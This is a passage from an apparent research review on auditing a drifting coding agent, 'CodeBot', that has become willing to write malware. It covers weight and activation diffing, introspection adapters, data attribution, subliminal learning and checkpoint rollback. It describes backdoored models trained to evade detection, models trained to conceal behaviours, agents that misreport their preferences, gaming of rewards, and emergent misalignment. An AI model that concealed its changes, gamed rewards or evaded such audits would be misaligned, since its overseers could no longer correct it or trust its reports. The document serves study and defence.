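Neither study tested an agent that had drifted slowly through varied experience, so their results are only indirect evidence of how well the methods would work on CodeBot. That depends largely on how CodeBot drifted. If it became more agreeable in every conversation, the change could have left a constant shift of the kind the Activation Difference Lens detects. But if it now gives way only when someone objects to a refusal, comparing the models on ordinary web text may not reveal the change. The first five tokens of a web page are too few to contain a request, a refusal and an objection, and the 30 positions that Diff Mining reads are rarely enough either.

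Comparing the two models on coding conversations instead of web pages should help. Blasi Núñez and colleagues found that training models to hide a secret word in a game shifted their activations roughly three to five times as much on prompts about the game as on neutral ones. The operator wouldn't know in advance which situations would reveal a change, so a sensible start would be a wide range of conversations, including arguments and complaints.

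Dilution is probably the bigger obstacle. Suppose 2% of CodeBot's sessions over six months rewarded it for abandoning a refusal. There would be 49 other sessions for each relevant one, whereas the most diluted models in these experiments had two parts of other data for each part of relevant data. What CodeBot learned in the other sessions could also crowd a change in refusals out of the token lists, as it could out of the strongest weight directions. When Kocher and colleagues mixed in more web text, pornographic words often rose in the rankings. In a Llama model trained on another model's written reasoning, the top tokens included "Hmm" and "Maybe".

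Intermediate checkpoints would help if the harmful lessons came in a burst. If they all came in one month, they would make up 12% of that month's sessions, and comparing checkpoints from the start and end of that month would exclude five months of unrelated learning. Checkpoints would help much less with a steady drift, because the harmful share would be the same every month and each month's change would be smaller.

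Some training methods could also hide the drift. Petrowitsch and colleagues trained backdoored models with a penalty for departing from the original model's predictions on prompts without the trigger. The hidden behaviour then fell far down the lists from both Diff Mining and the Activation Difference Lens, although a method based on the weight diff still found most of the backdoors. They added the penalty to evade detection, but an operator might add a similar one just to keep an agent's ordinary behaviour stable.

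A clear result from either method would therefore be worth following up, but finding no change would be weak evidence that CodeBot is unchanged. To measure how weak, the operator could plant a known change in a copy of the launch model, using realistic sessions in which only 2% teach that change, and check whether either method detects it.

### What to keep if the old model has to go

Both methods need the earlier model. If the operator has deleted the launch weights and every other copy, there is nothing to subtract.

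An earlier version of the model can sometimes take the old model's place. Minder and colleagues compared some of their false-fact models with versions from before chat training, so the differences came from all of that training as well as the planted facts. Agents identified the facts about as well as before. If CodeBot's developer built it from a public model, comparing the two might therefore reveal a recent and narrow change. A gradual change would be much harder to separate from everything else CodeBot had learned since.

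An operator who can't keep the launch weights could save the measurements these methods need before deleting the weights. The Activation Difference Lens needs only the old model's average activation at each of five positions, because the average of the differences equals the difference of the averages. With 4,096 numbers per activation, that is 20,480 numbers, or less than 100 kilobytes. Diff Mining needs the old model's logits in all 30,000 contexts. With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens and 16 bits per logit, they would take up about 9 gigabytes.

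Neither file would contain anything from users if the texts were public. But the operator would have to choose those texts at launch, before knowing what might go wrong, and couldn't test the old model on other texts later.

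## Training the changed model to describe its own change

CodeBot's operator could also ask CodeBot whether it has become more willing to write malware. This audit takes the least effort, and the answer is sometimes right. In *Tell me about yourself* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on examples of a behaviour without describing it, and found that the models could sometimes describe it afterwards.

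In *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) used three of the same set-ups, training models to prefer gambles to safe payments, to write insecure code, or to manipulate a user into saying a chosen word. They then asked the models questions such as "Do you write secure or insecure code?" The answers reflected the training 100% of the time for gambling, 82% for code and about 70% for the word game. A rank-1 adapter in a single layer did almost as well, so even a very small weight change can be enough for a model to describe itself accurately.

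These questions help the model a lot by naming the relevant behaviour and often offering two options. One also mentions that the model has been fine-tuned. An operator who can write such a question has already partly guessed the change. A model trained to choose gambles might also answer "risk" when offered "risk or safety" because it is still choosing gambles, rather than describing itself.

### Why the agent can't report the cause

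CodeBot's answers can't show which history led it to comply, because different histories can leave the same weights, and copies with the same weights give the same answers with the same probabilities. CodeBot can only infer a likely cause, as an outsider would.

*Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026) cites a 1977 study in which Nisbett and Wilson found that healthy people invent plausible reasons for their choices. A model's convincing explanation is no better as evidence of its actual reasons. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) had six leading models try to identify a teenager's writing, then told them the correct answer and asked them to explain their reasoning. DeepSeek V4 mentioned stereotyping in 68 of 114 explanations, far more than any other model. It also had the lowest accuracy and the highest stated confidence when it judged the answers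 blind.

### A preference can appear before the model can report it

In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model to make choices for 100 fictional characters. Each character had hidden numerical preferences, such as how much a washing machine's noise mattered compared with its price. The model learned only from the characters' choices, and in separate conversations it had to state the weight it gave each attribute.

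At checkpoint 1,000, the preferences inferred from the model's choices had a correlation of 0.82 with the intended preferences, but only 0.25 with the ones the model reported. By checkpoint 3,000, these correlations had risen to 0.92 and 0.83, although nobody had trained the model to report its preferences. Smaller models also learned to choose well, but their reports never matched their choices as closely, and two of them ended up with reports that were negatively correlated with their choices. CodeBot could therefore act on a new preference for some time before it could describe it accurately, if it ever could.

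Training a model directly on accurate reports of its preferences helps it describe them. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) describes an earlier experiment by Plunkett and colleagues in which this training raised the correlation between reported and actual preferences from about 0.5 to about 0.75 in new domains.

Learning from rewards may make a model worse at reporting its own changes. Agarwal (2026), in *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?*, trained Llama 3.1 8B to avoid five ingredients, including garlic and butter. The share of dishes without any of the five rose from 4% to about 90%. Agarwal then asked the model to list ingredients that a traditional chef would use but the model would avoid. On average it named 0.48 of the five before training, 0.16 after learning from example recipes, and 0.07 after learning from rewards. Training had also made it less likely to mention these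 ingredients when describing what a professional chef would use.

But when Agarwal asked the model which ingredients it would use itself, its answers matched its behaviour 87.8% of the time, while guesses based on how often it avoided each ingredient were right 77.4% of the time. CodeBot's operator may therefore learn more by asking what CodeBot would do with a specific request than by asking it to list its rules.

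### Diff Interpretation Tuning

*Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models* (Goel, Kim and colleagues, 2025) defines a general task called WeightDiffQA, which is to take a model, a fine-tuned version of it and a question about how they differ, and answer the question in ordinary language. Test cases are easy to make because researchers can choose an answer first, such as "basketball", and then fine-tune a model so that this answer is correct.

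Their method, Diff Interpretation Tuning, uses thousands of these cases as training data:

1. Choose a topic and have a language model write replies that keep bringing it up.
2. Fine-tune a copy of the original model on those replies. This produces a weight diff with a known label.
3. Repeat this for thousands of topics.
4. Add the same LoRA adapter to every changed copy, ask each one "What topic were you trained on?", and adjust the adapter until the copies give the right answers.
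5. Add the finished adapter to a model with an unknown change and ask it the same question.

Step 4 minimises

L(A) = −(1/n) Σ log P(yᵢ | qᵢ; θᵢ + A)

θᵢ is the weights of the i-th changed copy, A is the adapter, qᵢ is the question and yᵢ is the correct answer. P is the probability that the copy gives this answer with the adapter attached. An answer with a probability of 1% adds about 4.6 to the sum, and one with 90% adds about 0.1. Training changes only A, which every copy shares, so A has to work for many different weight diffs.

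In the main test, each copy brought up its topic only when a message began with "Your SEP code is" and the right three digits. Goel and colleagues trained the adapter on 4,660 copies and tested it on 100 others without giving it their codes. Another language model graded the answers from 1 to 5. For Qwen3-4B, the average grade was 4.76 with the adapter, 1.21 for a direct question without the adapter, and 1.38 for a set of 20 ordinary questions.

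The researchers also tested models with a different trigger, an invisible character in the user's message. In a second task, each model learned 100 invented news stories about one event and then had to state their shared headline, which it had never seen. The table shows the results for Qwen3-4B, including those with the two adapters swapped.

| Test | With the adapter | Direct question only |
|---|---|---|
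| Hidden topic, three-digit code | 4.76 | 1.21 |
| Hidden topic, invisible character at the start | 4.66 | 1.19 |
| Hidden topic, invisible character anywhere | 4.58 | 1.23 |
| News headline | 4.22 | 1.00 |
| Hidden topic, using the news adapter | 1.22 | 1.21 |
| News headline, using the topic adapter | 1.25 | 1.00 |

The swapped adapters were nearly useless. An adapter that has learned to name topics can't be expected to report a weaker tendency to refuse.

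The method also failed to recover triggers. Goel and colleagues trained new adapters to state the three-digit code instead of the topic, but these got none of the 100 test codes right in any of five models. They suggest that finding a trigger may be inherently harder than finding the behaviour it switches on. A password system can check a password while storing only a scrambled version of it, and a model may detect its trigger in a similar way. For CodeBot, such an adapter might produce "I write malware" but leave out "when the user objects to a refusal", which the operator needs to reproduce the problem.

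Once trained, the adapter needs only the changed model, so an operator who plans to delete the launch weights could first use them to train an adapter.

### Whether newer methods generalise better

In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) extended the method to a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. They trained their main adapter on about 600 fine-tuned models, which covered six kinds of behaviour, including backdoors and harmful role-play. A second round of training taught it to prefer accurate descriptions to invented ones. They tested it on AuditBench, a set of 56 models that have hidden behaviours and were trained not to confess to them. An auditing agent using the adapter included the right behaviour among its ten guesses 59% of the time, compared with 53% when using the next-best tool.

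This is much broader generalisation than Goel and colleagues achieved, and Shenoy and colleagues consider the larger model the most important reason. Training on more kinds of behaviour helped less. With a smaller model, going from one kind to five raised the rate of correct descriptions on AuditBench from 1.9% to 10.0%, and adding two more brought no further improvement.

An operator also can't easily predict when such an adapter will work. Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, tried an introspection adapter on seven planted behaviours. They asked each model 100 questions, five times each, and counted a question as a success if any of its answers described the behaviour. The adapter succeeded on every question for a model that slipped French phrases into English replies, but on none for a model that switched entirely to French.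 At least 99% of the second model's answers confidently described some other behaviour. Changing only the fine-tuning settings for the first model reduced the adapter's success rate from almost perfect to almost zero.

Kutsyk and Zieliński's own method, which trains a separate adapter for each model, was more consistent. It succeeded on 66% of questions on average, compared with 39% for the other method. However, it needs the data that caused the change, and CodeBot's operator has discarded that data. Simulated conversations would help only if the operator guessed the cause correctly.

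Nobody set out to weaken CodeBot's refusals, so its drift differs from the planted behaviours in these tests. Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) studied a more similar problem in *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*. They collected 213 publicly available fine-tuned models, many trained for purposes unrelated to safety, and measured how each one's responses to harmful requests had changed. They then trained adapters to make the models report whether they had become safer, riskier or neither in areas such as fraud and malware.

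For new Qwen models in areas covered by the training, the best adapter was right 72.6% of the time, compared with 64.6% for always giving the most common answer from the training data. When the areas were also new, the figures were 56.3% and 48.4%. For Gemma models in new areas, they were 51.9% and 51.0%, so the adapter added almost nothing. A simple classifier that used the models' internal states was competitive with the adapters, but it couldn't describe a change in words.

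In *Imprint Reader*, Chen, Lin and Shao (2026) trained a separate copy of the original model to describe weight changes. They added an unknown change to this copy and asked it what had changed, without hinting at the subject. Even with 100 attempts at each change, the copy correctly described only 16% of new behaviours and 2% of new facts.

Recovering detailed rules is harder still. In *From LoRA to Language*, Swadha, Shekar and colleagues (2026) tried to reconstruct the written instructions behind an adapter. Their method recovered 39% to 44% of the key points when training had made the model memorise the instructions, but 1% to 2% when the model had learned only from behaviour that followed them. A version of the method trained specifically for the second case recovered about 7%. CodeBot learned from feedback on its behaviour, so its situation is closer to the second case.

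### Checking the report

The operator should treat a report like "I help with malware when users object" as a hypothesis. To test it, the operator can write malware requests, add user objections, and compare the responses of the launch model and the current one. This confirms what the change does even if the report was a lucky guess. The operator should test the current model without the adapter, because *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) found that training a model to predict its own behaviour also changes that behaviour.

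The operator should also run the adapter on models that don't have the suspected change. Shenoy and colleagues warn that their adapter often makes a model report behaviours from the adapter's training set that the model doesn't have, especially when they attach it to the original model. If the launch version of CodeBot gives the same report, the report is not evidence of a change in the past six months. Chen and colleagues build this check into training by including empty and random weight changes, for which the right answer is that nothing meaningful changed.

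An experiment by Swadha and colleagues shows why a similar check matters when another AI agent writes the report. The agent compared a model before and after training on a household game, then wrote instructions to help the original model play. These instructions raised the original model's win rate from 25% to 58%, but instructions the agent wrote after studying a model trained on a different task raised it to 52%. Most of the useful advice evidently came from the agent's general knowledge. The agent was better at identifying an arbitrary habit that it couldn't have guessed, such as checking the inventory just before the winning move. It described the right habit in 10 of 12 sessions and never the wrong one.

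Some claims are hard to test through behaviour because the situation is rare or the claim concerns the model's reasoning. Atkinson and colleagues looked inside models for evidence that their choices and reports had a common cause. They estimated how much each part of an adapter contributed to the choices and to the reports, then compared the two patterns. On a scale where 1 means identical patterns, the average was 0.34 for 32 models with accurate reports and 0.08 for 32 with inaccurate ones. The two groups' scores overlapped, so the test can't show whether a particular agent's report is accurate.

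If the adapter finds nothing, that is weak evidence that CodeBot hasn't changed. Kutsyk and Zieliński checked a model several times as it learned to switch to French. Its answers described the behaviour for at most 8% of questions when it had only partly learned it, and for over 50% once it had largely learned it. A slow drift could stay at the partly learned stage for a long time.

The adapter may also miss changes that came before the checkpoint used to train it. Shenoy and colleagues found that models described a behaviour in 22% to 26% of answers if it arose after that checkpoint, but in only 8% to 10% if it was already present at the checkpoint.

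### If the agent has learned to misreport

CodeBot could learn to misreport its preferences without any plan to deceive. If users reward reassuring answers, it might learn to call itself cautious from the same updates that weaken its refusals.

The AuditBench results suggest that an adapter can often overcome training of this kind. Shenoy and colleagues' adapter produced at least one correct description for 50 of the 56 models. The Llama model trained to conceal its 52 planted biases admitted to 16 of them with the adapter and 2 without it. But it never stated that it was trying to please reward models, the aim that connected the biases. CodeBot might similarly admit that it accepts excuses and praises bad code without stating that it seeks approval.

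None of these models had learned to conceal anything specifically from an introspection adapter. If CodeBot's operator penalised the agent for what the adapter revealed, the updates would reinforce any change that stopped the adapter from reporting the problem, even if the problem remained. The operator should therefore run the adapter on a frozen copy of the agent and keep the adapter's reports out of the reward.

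A separate reader doesn't fully solve this problem. Chen and colleagues' reader adds the suspicious weight change to its own weights, so a change that teaches concealment could affect the reader too. *W2T* (Han, Neri and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by training a network to read an adapter's weights as data, without running the model. But that network only classifies adapters and predicts their performance, so an operator couldn't use it to ask what CodeBot now prefers.

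## When the training data itself would not explain the change

A complete event log would save CodeBot's operator much of this investigation by showing, for example, whether a disputed conversation had contributed to an update. But a preference can come from data that contain no sign of it, so an auditor could read the responsible entries without recognising them.

### A preference for cats learned from numbers

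The cat-loving model that Minder and colleagues examined is a case of subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment on open models:

1. Instruct a "teacher" model to love cats, and have it continue lists of three-digit numbers.
2. Discard any reply that contains anything except numbers and separators.
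3. Fine-tune a "student" model on 10,000 of the remaining replies, without the instruction about cats.
4. Ask the student questions such as "What is your favorite animal?"

With Qwen2.5-7B and a rank-8 adapter, the share of answers mentioning cats rose from 9.5% to 39.0%.

The effect of the numbers depends on the teacher and student sharing a starting model, so a file that changes one model may do nothing to another. Schrodi and colleagues, cited by Nief and colleagues, traced the effect to the places where the teacher and student would choose different numbers. When training skipped those places, the student did not pick up the preference. An auditor would therefore need both models, as well as the log, to find the entries that mattered.

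Subliminal learning is also fragile. Nief and colleagues found that it disappeared with full fine-tuning and depended heavily on the adapter's rank. At rank 128, the student mentioned cats in only 1.4% of answers, yet the same rank gave the strongest result for eagles (71.9%, up from 4.7%). The effect also depended on the opening instructions. A student trained with instructions that called it Qwen mentioned cats in only 1.0% of answers when the instructions called it ChatGPT instead. However, Cloud and colleagues found strong and consistent effects through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, whose training method OpenAI doesn't disclose. The danger for CodeBot would come mainly from training on text written by other copies of itself, because they share its starting weights.

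### Narrow lessons with broad effects

In emergent misalignment, the training data are visibly bad, but the model's behaviour gets worse in ways the data never demonstrated. Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on about 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. Its answers to unrelated questions then included expressions of willingness to harm people and a wish to take over the world. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports a misalignment rate of 20% on eight questions selected for their interesting results, but 6% on 48 questions chosen in advance.

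When the requests said that the insecure code was for educational purposes, the resulting model did not show broad misalignment on the original tests. A log that stored CodeBot's code but not the user's stated reason would therefore omit information that can determine whether a model becomes broadly misaligned.

Even with a full record of the training examples, auditors may not be able to predict what a model will learn from them. Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure code, using two random seeds, which fix the chance elements of training. Two models, both with more than 200 billion parameters, became broadly misaligned with both seeds, and three others did so with only one. Other studies found the effect more widely. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports a fall in alignment in all four model families it tested, including GPT-4.1. In *Data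 Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026), Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues trained four models with only 7 to 27 billion parameters on subtly harmful medical, legal and security advice, and found misalignment rates of 17% to 35%.

The timing of a change can also mislead an auditor. In the cases where Schreiber and Goldstein found broad misalignment, it appeared only after the models had learned, on average, 93% of the coding task. The training examples at that point were of the same kind as the earlier ones, so an auditor searching the log for a turning point would have found nothing unusual.

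Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, offer an explanation based on what the model already contained. They found a "toxic persona" feature in GPT-4o. Strengthening it made the original model misaligned, and weakening it made misaligned models behave better. Bad advice may therefore amplify a character that the model learned much earlier from ordinary text. The team also produced emergent misalignment through reinforcement learning, with a grader that rewarded wrong answers. A single-number reward contains far less information than a written example, so the details of the bad character probably came from the model. CodeBot's feedback is also of this kind, and its log might show only which replies users rewarded.

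*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) adds to the evidence that the starting model matters. The model's activations on the test questions before fine-tuning could predict how aligned its answers would be afterwards.

The form of the data matters too. Vetter and colleagues searched a million web documents for text that activated the misaligned features, and found stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on those documents did not reliably cause misalignment, but it did when a model had first turned the material into questions and answers. In *TAME*, Masud and Parvez (2026) scored individual tokens in bad medical advice by how much fine-tuning had raised their likelihood. In Llama, the high-scoring tokens tended to express unwarranted certainty, and medical terms were underrepresented among them. Excluding the high-scoring tokens from training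 cut misalignment 23-fold in Llama and 36-fold in Qwen, while excluding the same number at random had no effect. An auditor who sorted a log by subject could easily miss a pattern like this.

Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found in *Conditional misalignment* that diluted data can still cause harm. In autumn 2026, researchers reported the same of both screened and diluted data.

### Estimating which examples mattered

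Training-data attribution is the main tool for using a log to explain what caused a change. It estimates how a model's behaviour would differ if a particular example had been missing from its training. Retraining the model once without each example would measure this directly, but would require an infeasible amount of computation.

Influence functions approximate the answer. Let φ(θ) measure the behaviour in question, such as the probability that CodeBot complies with a malware request, and let ℓ(z; θ) be the model's loss on example z. The influence of z is

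I(z) = −∇φ(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z; θ)

As before, the gradient ∇ℓ describes how z pushes the weights. The Hessian, H, measures how sharply the total training loss curves in each direction, and H⁻¹ shrinks the push in directions where moving the weights would quickly raise the loss on the rest of the data. ∇φ then converts the movement of the weights into a change in behaviour. Removing z should change φ by roughly −I(z).

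Suppose an agent's only weight is the average of its rewards, which were 0, 0, 0 and 4. The weight is 1, and the formula gives the last reward an influence of (4 − 1)/4 = 0.75. The predicted weight without that reward is therefore 0.25, but retraining on the other three gives 0, so the predicted change is 25% too small. With 100 rewards, it would be only 1% too small.

The formula is harder to apply to neural networks. It assumes that training has settled at a minimum of the loss, which networks seldom reach and an agent that keeps learning cannot be expected to reach. H is also too large to calculate for a language model, so practical methods approximate it or, in the simplest case, ignore it and compare gradients directly, much as SELECT does.

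Computing time is a further obstacle. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) reports that influence functions took 1,161 seconds to score 1,000 examples, not counting the time to approximate the inverse Hessian, H⁻¹. At that speed, scoring a million CodeBot sessions would take about 13 days. A faster method, which measures how strongly each example activates a persona vector, took 57 seconds per 1,000 examples, or about 16 hours per million. It worked well when the training data resembled the unwanted behaviour, but sometimes failed completely on data containing mistakes in school mathematics. It would probably also miss number sequences that make a model love cats.

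### How well the estimates match retraining

In *MAGIC*, Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) do not assume that training has settled. Their method starts from the final behaviour and works backwards through every training step, calculating how each example affected the result, including through its effect on later steps. They tested it by removing a random 1% of the data and retraining. For Gemma-2B, a small language model, the predicted and actual losses correlated at 0.97, while older methods did no better than chance. For a small image classifier, the correlation was 0.96, compared with 0.25 for older methods. The predictions became less accurate when the team removed more data, up to 20%.

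Analysing each behaviour that an auditor asks about takes three to five times as much computation as the original training. The method also has to reproduce the training run exactly, so besides the saved conversations it needs their original order, the random choices made during training, and the training states or a way to recompute them.

Ordinary influence functions can point to the wrong examples. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, trained language models with and without the sentences that contained a particular fact or grammatical pattern, then checked whether the method ranked those sentences highly. Up to 86% of the top ten examples contained the target for one grammatical pattern, compared with at most 35% for facts. In the models trained on Wikipedia, about two-thirds of the top examples mentioned only one half of the fact, such as Paris but not France.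 Sindlinger and colleagues consider most of the other high-ranking examples indirectly relevant, but warn that such errors could lead to unwarranted blame. If CodeBot's operator asked what made it write malware, the top results might include sessions that mention malware but had little to do with the change.

A plain keyword search found one of the grammatical patterns perfectly, while the best influence method reached 30%. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) describes the wider evidence as conflicting, with keyword search doing better on some benchmarks and worse on others.

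In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) tested attribution on emergent misalignment. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 5,900 examples of bad career advice, which made about 45% of its answers misaligned. They then removed a fifth of the examples and retrained the model 12 times for each comparison.

| Examples removed | Misaligned answers after retraining |
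|---|---|
| None | About 45% |
| A random 20% | About 45% |
| The 20% with the most influence | About 40% |
| The 20% with the least influence | Almost 55% |

The scores were informative, but even the best choice of examples removed only a small part of the problem because the cause was highly redundant. A random 5% of the data, about 295 examples, produced as much misalignment as the full set. In such cases, almost any single example could be missing without changing the outcome, even though the examples together caused it.

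The ranking also depended on the model. Paulo and colleagues found that scores from different models were sometimes negatively correlated, and that a model's own scores worked best for choosing which examples to remove. The scores did not explain why an example mattered. Influential examples tended to be more overconfident and more clearly wrong, but selecting examples by those qualities worked less well than using the scores.

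### Change through the agent's own reflection

An agent might also revise its values by thinking about them, so a change may have no single outside cause. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* argues this using Richard Ngo's idea of value systematization, in which an agent comes to treat its earlier values as special cases of a simpler and broader one. Ngo's example is a person who begins with ordinary moral intuitions and becomes a utilitarian, caring mainly about maximising welfare.

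Reflection is useful to an agent working towards a goal, because the agent sometimes has to ask whether a smaller goal along the way is worth pursuing. It might then question its main goals, especially when two of them conflict or it meets a situation that human preferences don't clearly cover. If the agent keeps learning, its conclusions could change its weights.

An agent might not question its high-level goals, since it can think about how to achieve a goal without asking whether the goal is worthwhile, and developers may train it not to question its instructions. The post acknowledges that the step to questioning high-level goals is less certain, and that several other researchers disagree with its account of what would trigger value systematization. It offers no experiment showing value systematization in an AI agent. It also says that some changes of this kind would be desirable.

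If CodeBot's preferences changed this way, the log might contain thousands of ordinary sessions in which it had reasons both to help the user and to refuse. Any of them could have led CodeBot to put helpfulness first, and without that session, another might have had the same effect. A log that included the agent's written reasoning could be more useful, though that reasoning would be open to the same doubts as the agent's self-reports.

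### What a complete log would have added

With a log, CodeBot's operator could list candidate causes and rule out anything that never entered an update. The log would be most useful, though, for replaying the training. If it were detailed enough, and the operator also had the launch weights and the update rule, they could leave out all sessions with users who claimed to work in security, run the updates again and see whether CodeBot's refusals still disappeared.

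An operator can use replay to find a cause that nobody would recognise by reading the training data. If one of 1,024 batches of numbers had given CodeBot a love of cats, the operator could rerun training on half the batches, keep whichever half produced the preference, and repeat. Ten rounds would identify the batch, provided that its effect didn't depend on the others. The operator could then train a version without that batch, but would still not know why those numbers produced the preference.

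The search fails when the causes are redundant, as they were with the bad career advice. Either half of the data would produce the misalignment, so no round would narrow the list. The operator would have to remove a whole category of examples, and would need some idea of which one to try.

Replay is also less exact for an agent in use than for a model trained on a fixed dataset. Suppose the operator leaves one customer's March feedback out of the replay. CodeBot's April replies would have been slightly different, and users would have responded differently. The log contains only the responses to the replies CodeBot actually gave. A replay can therefore show how the recorded events would have affected this altered CodeBot, but not which events it would have encountered.

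## Returning to a saved checkpoint

CodeBot's operator has no log to replay, but may have saved earlier versions of the agent. Restoring one takes more than putting back the old weights, because anything the operator doesn't restore can bring the harmful preference back.

### What a checkpoint has to contain

*Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (Lonkar, 2026) describes an agent as a model together with its prompts, persistent memory, tools, control logic and governing constraints. Suppose the operator restores CodeBot's launch weights but leaves a note in its memory that users who claim to work in security are usually telling the truth. CodeBot reads the note, accepts the excuse and pleases the user, and the next updates start training the same behavior back into the weights.

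The text parts of an agent are the easiest to restore. *ChronoMem* (2026) presents version control that returns an agent's whole text memory to an earlier state. LinkedIn's customer-support agent keeps long-term knowledge only in versioned files, according to *Self-evolving Agentic Customer Support System at LinkedIn* (2026), so its operator can go back to the previous version. Undoing a harmful weight change may instead require a checkpoint or a new training run, according to *Agentic Visual Generation* (2026).

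An agent that will go on learning also needs its optimizer state, the running averages that help determine each training step. SNIA (2026), a storage industry association, adds the state of the random-number generator and descriptive metadata. *Check-N-Run* (Eisenman, Matam and colleagues, 2020) describes a system at Facebook that also saves the state of the machines feeding in training data. MLCommons, which runs industry benchmarks, puts a full checkpoint for a model with 70 billion weights at 912 GB, while the weights alone take 140 GB at two bytes each.

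Abdullah X (2025) points out in *Unlearning at Scale* that two agents with the same weights but different optimizer states will learn differently in the future. A simple optimizer keeps a running total of the pushes that recent events exerted on each weight. At every step it shrinks the total by 10%, adds the newest push and moves the weight in proportion to the result. If the operator restores the weights but keeps the old total, the weights will drift in the old direction even if new events exert no push. The extra movement adds up to 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.73 + … = 9 times the last step before the rollback. That is small compared with months of updates, so stale optimizer state alone is unlikely to bring back a preference that the rollback removed.

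A rollback can fail when a system keeps two copies of the weights. Many systems train a precise 32-bit copy and serve users a rounded 16-bit one. Miahi and Belilovsky (2026) found in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* that rounding hides about 99% of the weight changes in a typical reinforcement learning step. A weight of 0.02 that moves by 0.000003 per step may need about 20 steps in the same direction before its served value changes, but the training copy accumulates every change. If the operator restores only the served copy, the next release will overwrite it with weights that still contain the harmful preference.

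Restoring even a complete checkpoint doesn't change the reward used in training. Jackson and colleagues found that their coding assistant had learned to issue broken commands on tasks it was likely to fail, because their system discarded examples with broken commands and so never penalised them. It also learned to ask clarifying questions when an edit was risky, since it wasn't penalised for code it didn't write. The team fixed both problems by changing how training handled these responses. If they had only restored older weights and resumed training, the assistant could have learned the same behaviours again.

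A preference can also return through training data. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces a growing habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins to a reward meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality. OpenAI removed the reward, but GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, and its data contained many examples of the habit. GPT-5.5 mentioned the creatures even more often than its predecessor. CodeBot's operator would have to check any data intended for later training for the changed agent's output.

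Restoring a checkpoint cannot undo what the agent has already done in the outside world. If CodeBot has given someone working malware, that person will still have it after the rollback.

### Searching for the first failure

Suppose CodeBot is updated every five hours and its operator saves the weights after each update. A year produces about 1,752 checkpoints, or about 245 TB at 140 GB each. The operator then discovers the harmful behaviour and has a test for it.

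If every checkpoint fails the test after some point and none fails before it, binary search can find the first failure. The operator tests the middle checkpoint, keeps the half that must contain the first failure, and repeats. Eleven tests are enough for up to 2,048 checkpoints. *MGit* (Hao, Mendoza and colleagues, 2023) describes a version-control system for models that supports this kind of search.

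An unreliable test can send the search into the wrong half of the remaining checkpoints. If a test gives the wrong result 10% of the time, the chance that all 11 results are right is 0.9¹¹, or about 31%. Taking the majority of five runs at each checkpoint raises the chance to about 91%, but requires 55 runs.

With gradual drift, there may be no meaningful first failure. If CodeBot's rate of giving in to objections rose steadily from 0% to 60% over the year, each update added about 0.03 percentage points, far too little to distinguish neighbouring checkpoints in practice. The operator can instead choose a threshold and look for where the rate crosses it. Gretta and Price (2023), in *Sharp Noisy Binary Search with Monotonic Probabilities*, show that this takes about

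(2τ(1−τ)/ε²) × ln n

runs, ignoring smaller terms, where τ is the threshold, ε is the acceptable error and n is the number of checkpoints. Finding where the rate passes 50%, to within 10 percentage points, takes about 370 runs. An operator worried about malware would probably choose a lower threshold, and finding where the rate passes 5%, to within 2 points, takes about 1,800.

Simple repetition takes more runs. For the 50% threshold, about 170 runs at each of 11 checkpoints, or roughly 1,900 in total, would keep the overall risk of a serious wrong turn near 5%. But each run is only a short conversation, and loading a 140 GB checkpoint may take much longer, so simple repetition could be faster than a method that uses fewer runs but switches checkpoints more often.

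The crossing point is also less useful for finding the cause than the point of a sudden failure would be. If the drift was steady, the updates near 5% contributed no more to it than those near 20%.

Binary search can miss behaviour that comes and goes. *Semantic Anchoring for Robotic Action Representations* (2026) tracked how well a robot-control model's internal representations preserved the meaning of its actions. The measure fell sharply early in fine-tuning, partly recovered and then fell again. Suppose CodeBot fails from checkpoint 300 to 400, recovers, and fails again from 1,200 onwards. The search starts at 876, finds a pass and discards everything earlier, so it misses the first episode. Testing every 50th checkpoint beforehand would take 35 tests and catch any episode lasting at least 50 updates, or about ten days.

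### Choosing a good version without an old test

Often nobody has a test for a harm until after it appears. OpenAI found the goblin habit while looking into user complaints that the model was overfamiliar, not through a failed evaluation. ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1.

Stored checkpoints let an operator write a new test and run it on earlier versions of the agent, which old test reports alone don't allow. The operator should also load the memories and instructions from the same date, because the weights might pass the test alone but fail when combined with them.

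A checkpoint that passes testing may still contain an early form of the preference, or one that appears only with an unknown trigger. The operator should therefore go back some distance before the earliest detected failure, although going back further loses more useful learning. The right distance is hard to say in advance. The late onset of misalignment that Schreiber and Goldstein observed would leave many clean checkpoints. However, *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports a fine-tuned model that gave misaligned answers 30.0% of the time a quarter of the way through training, the earliest point tested, and 27.7% at the end. None of the four checkpoints tested would have been safe to return to.

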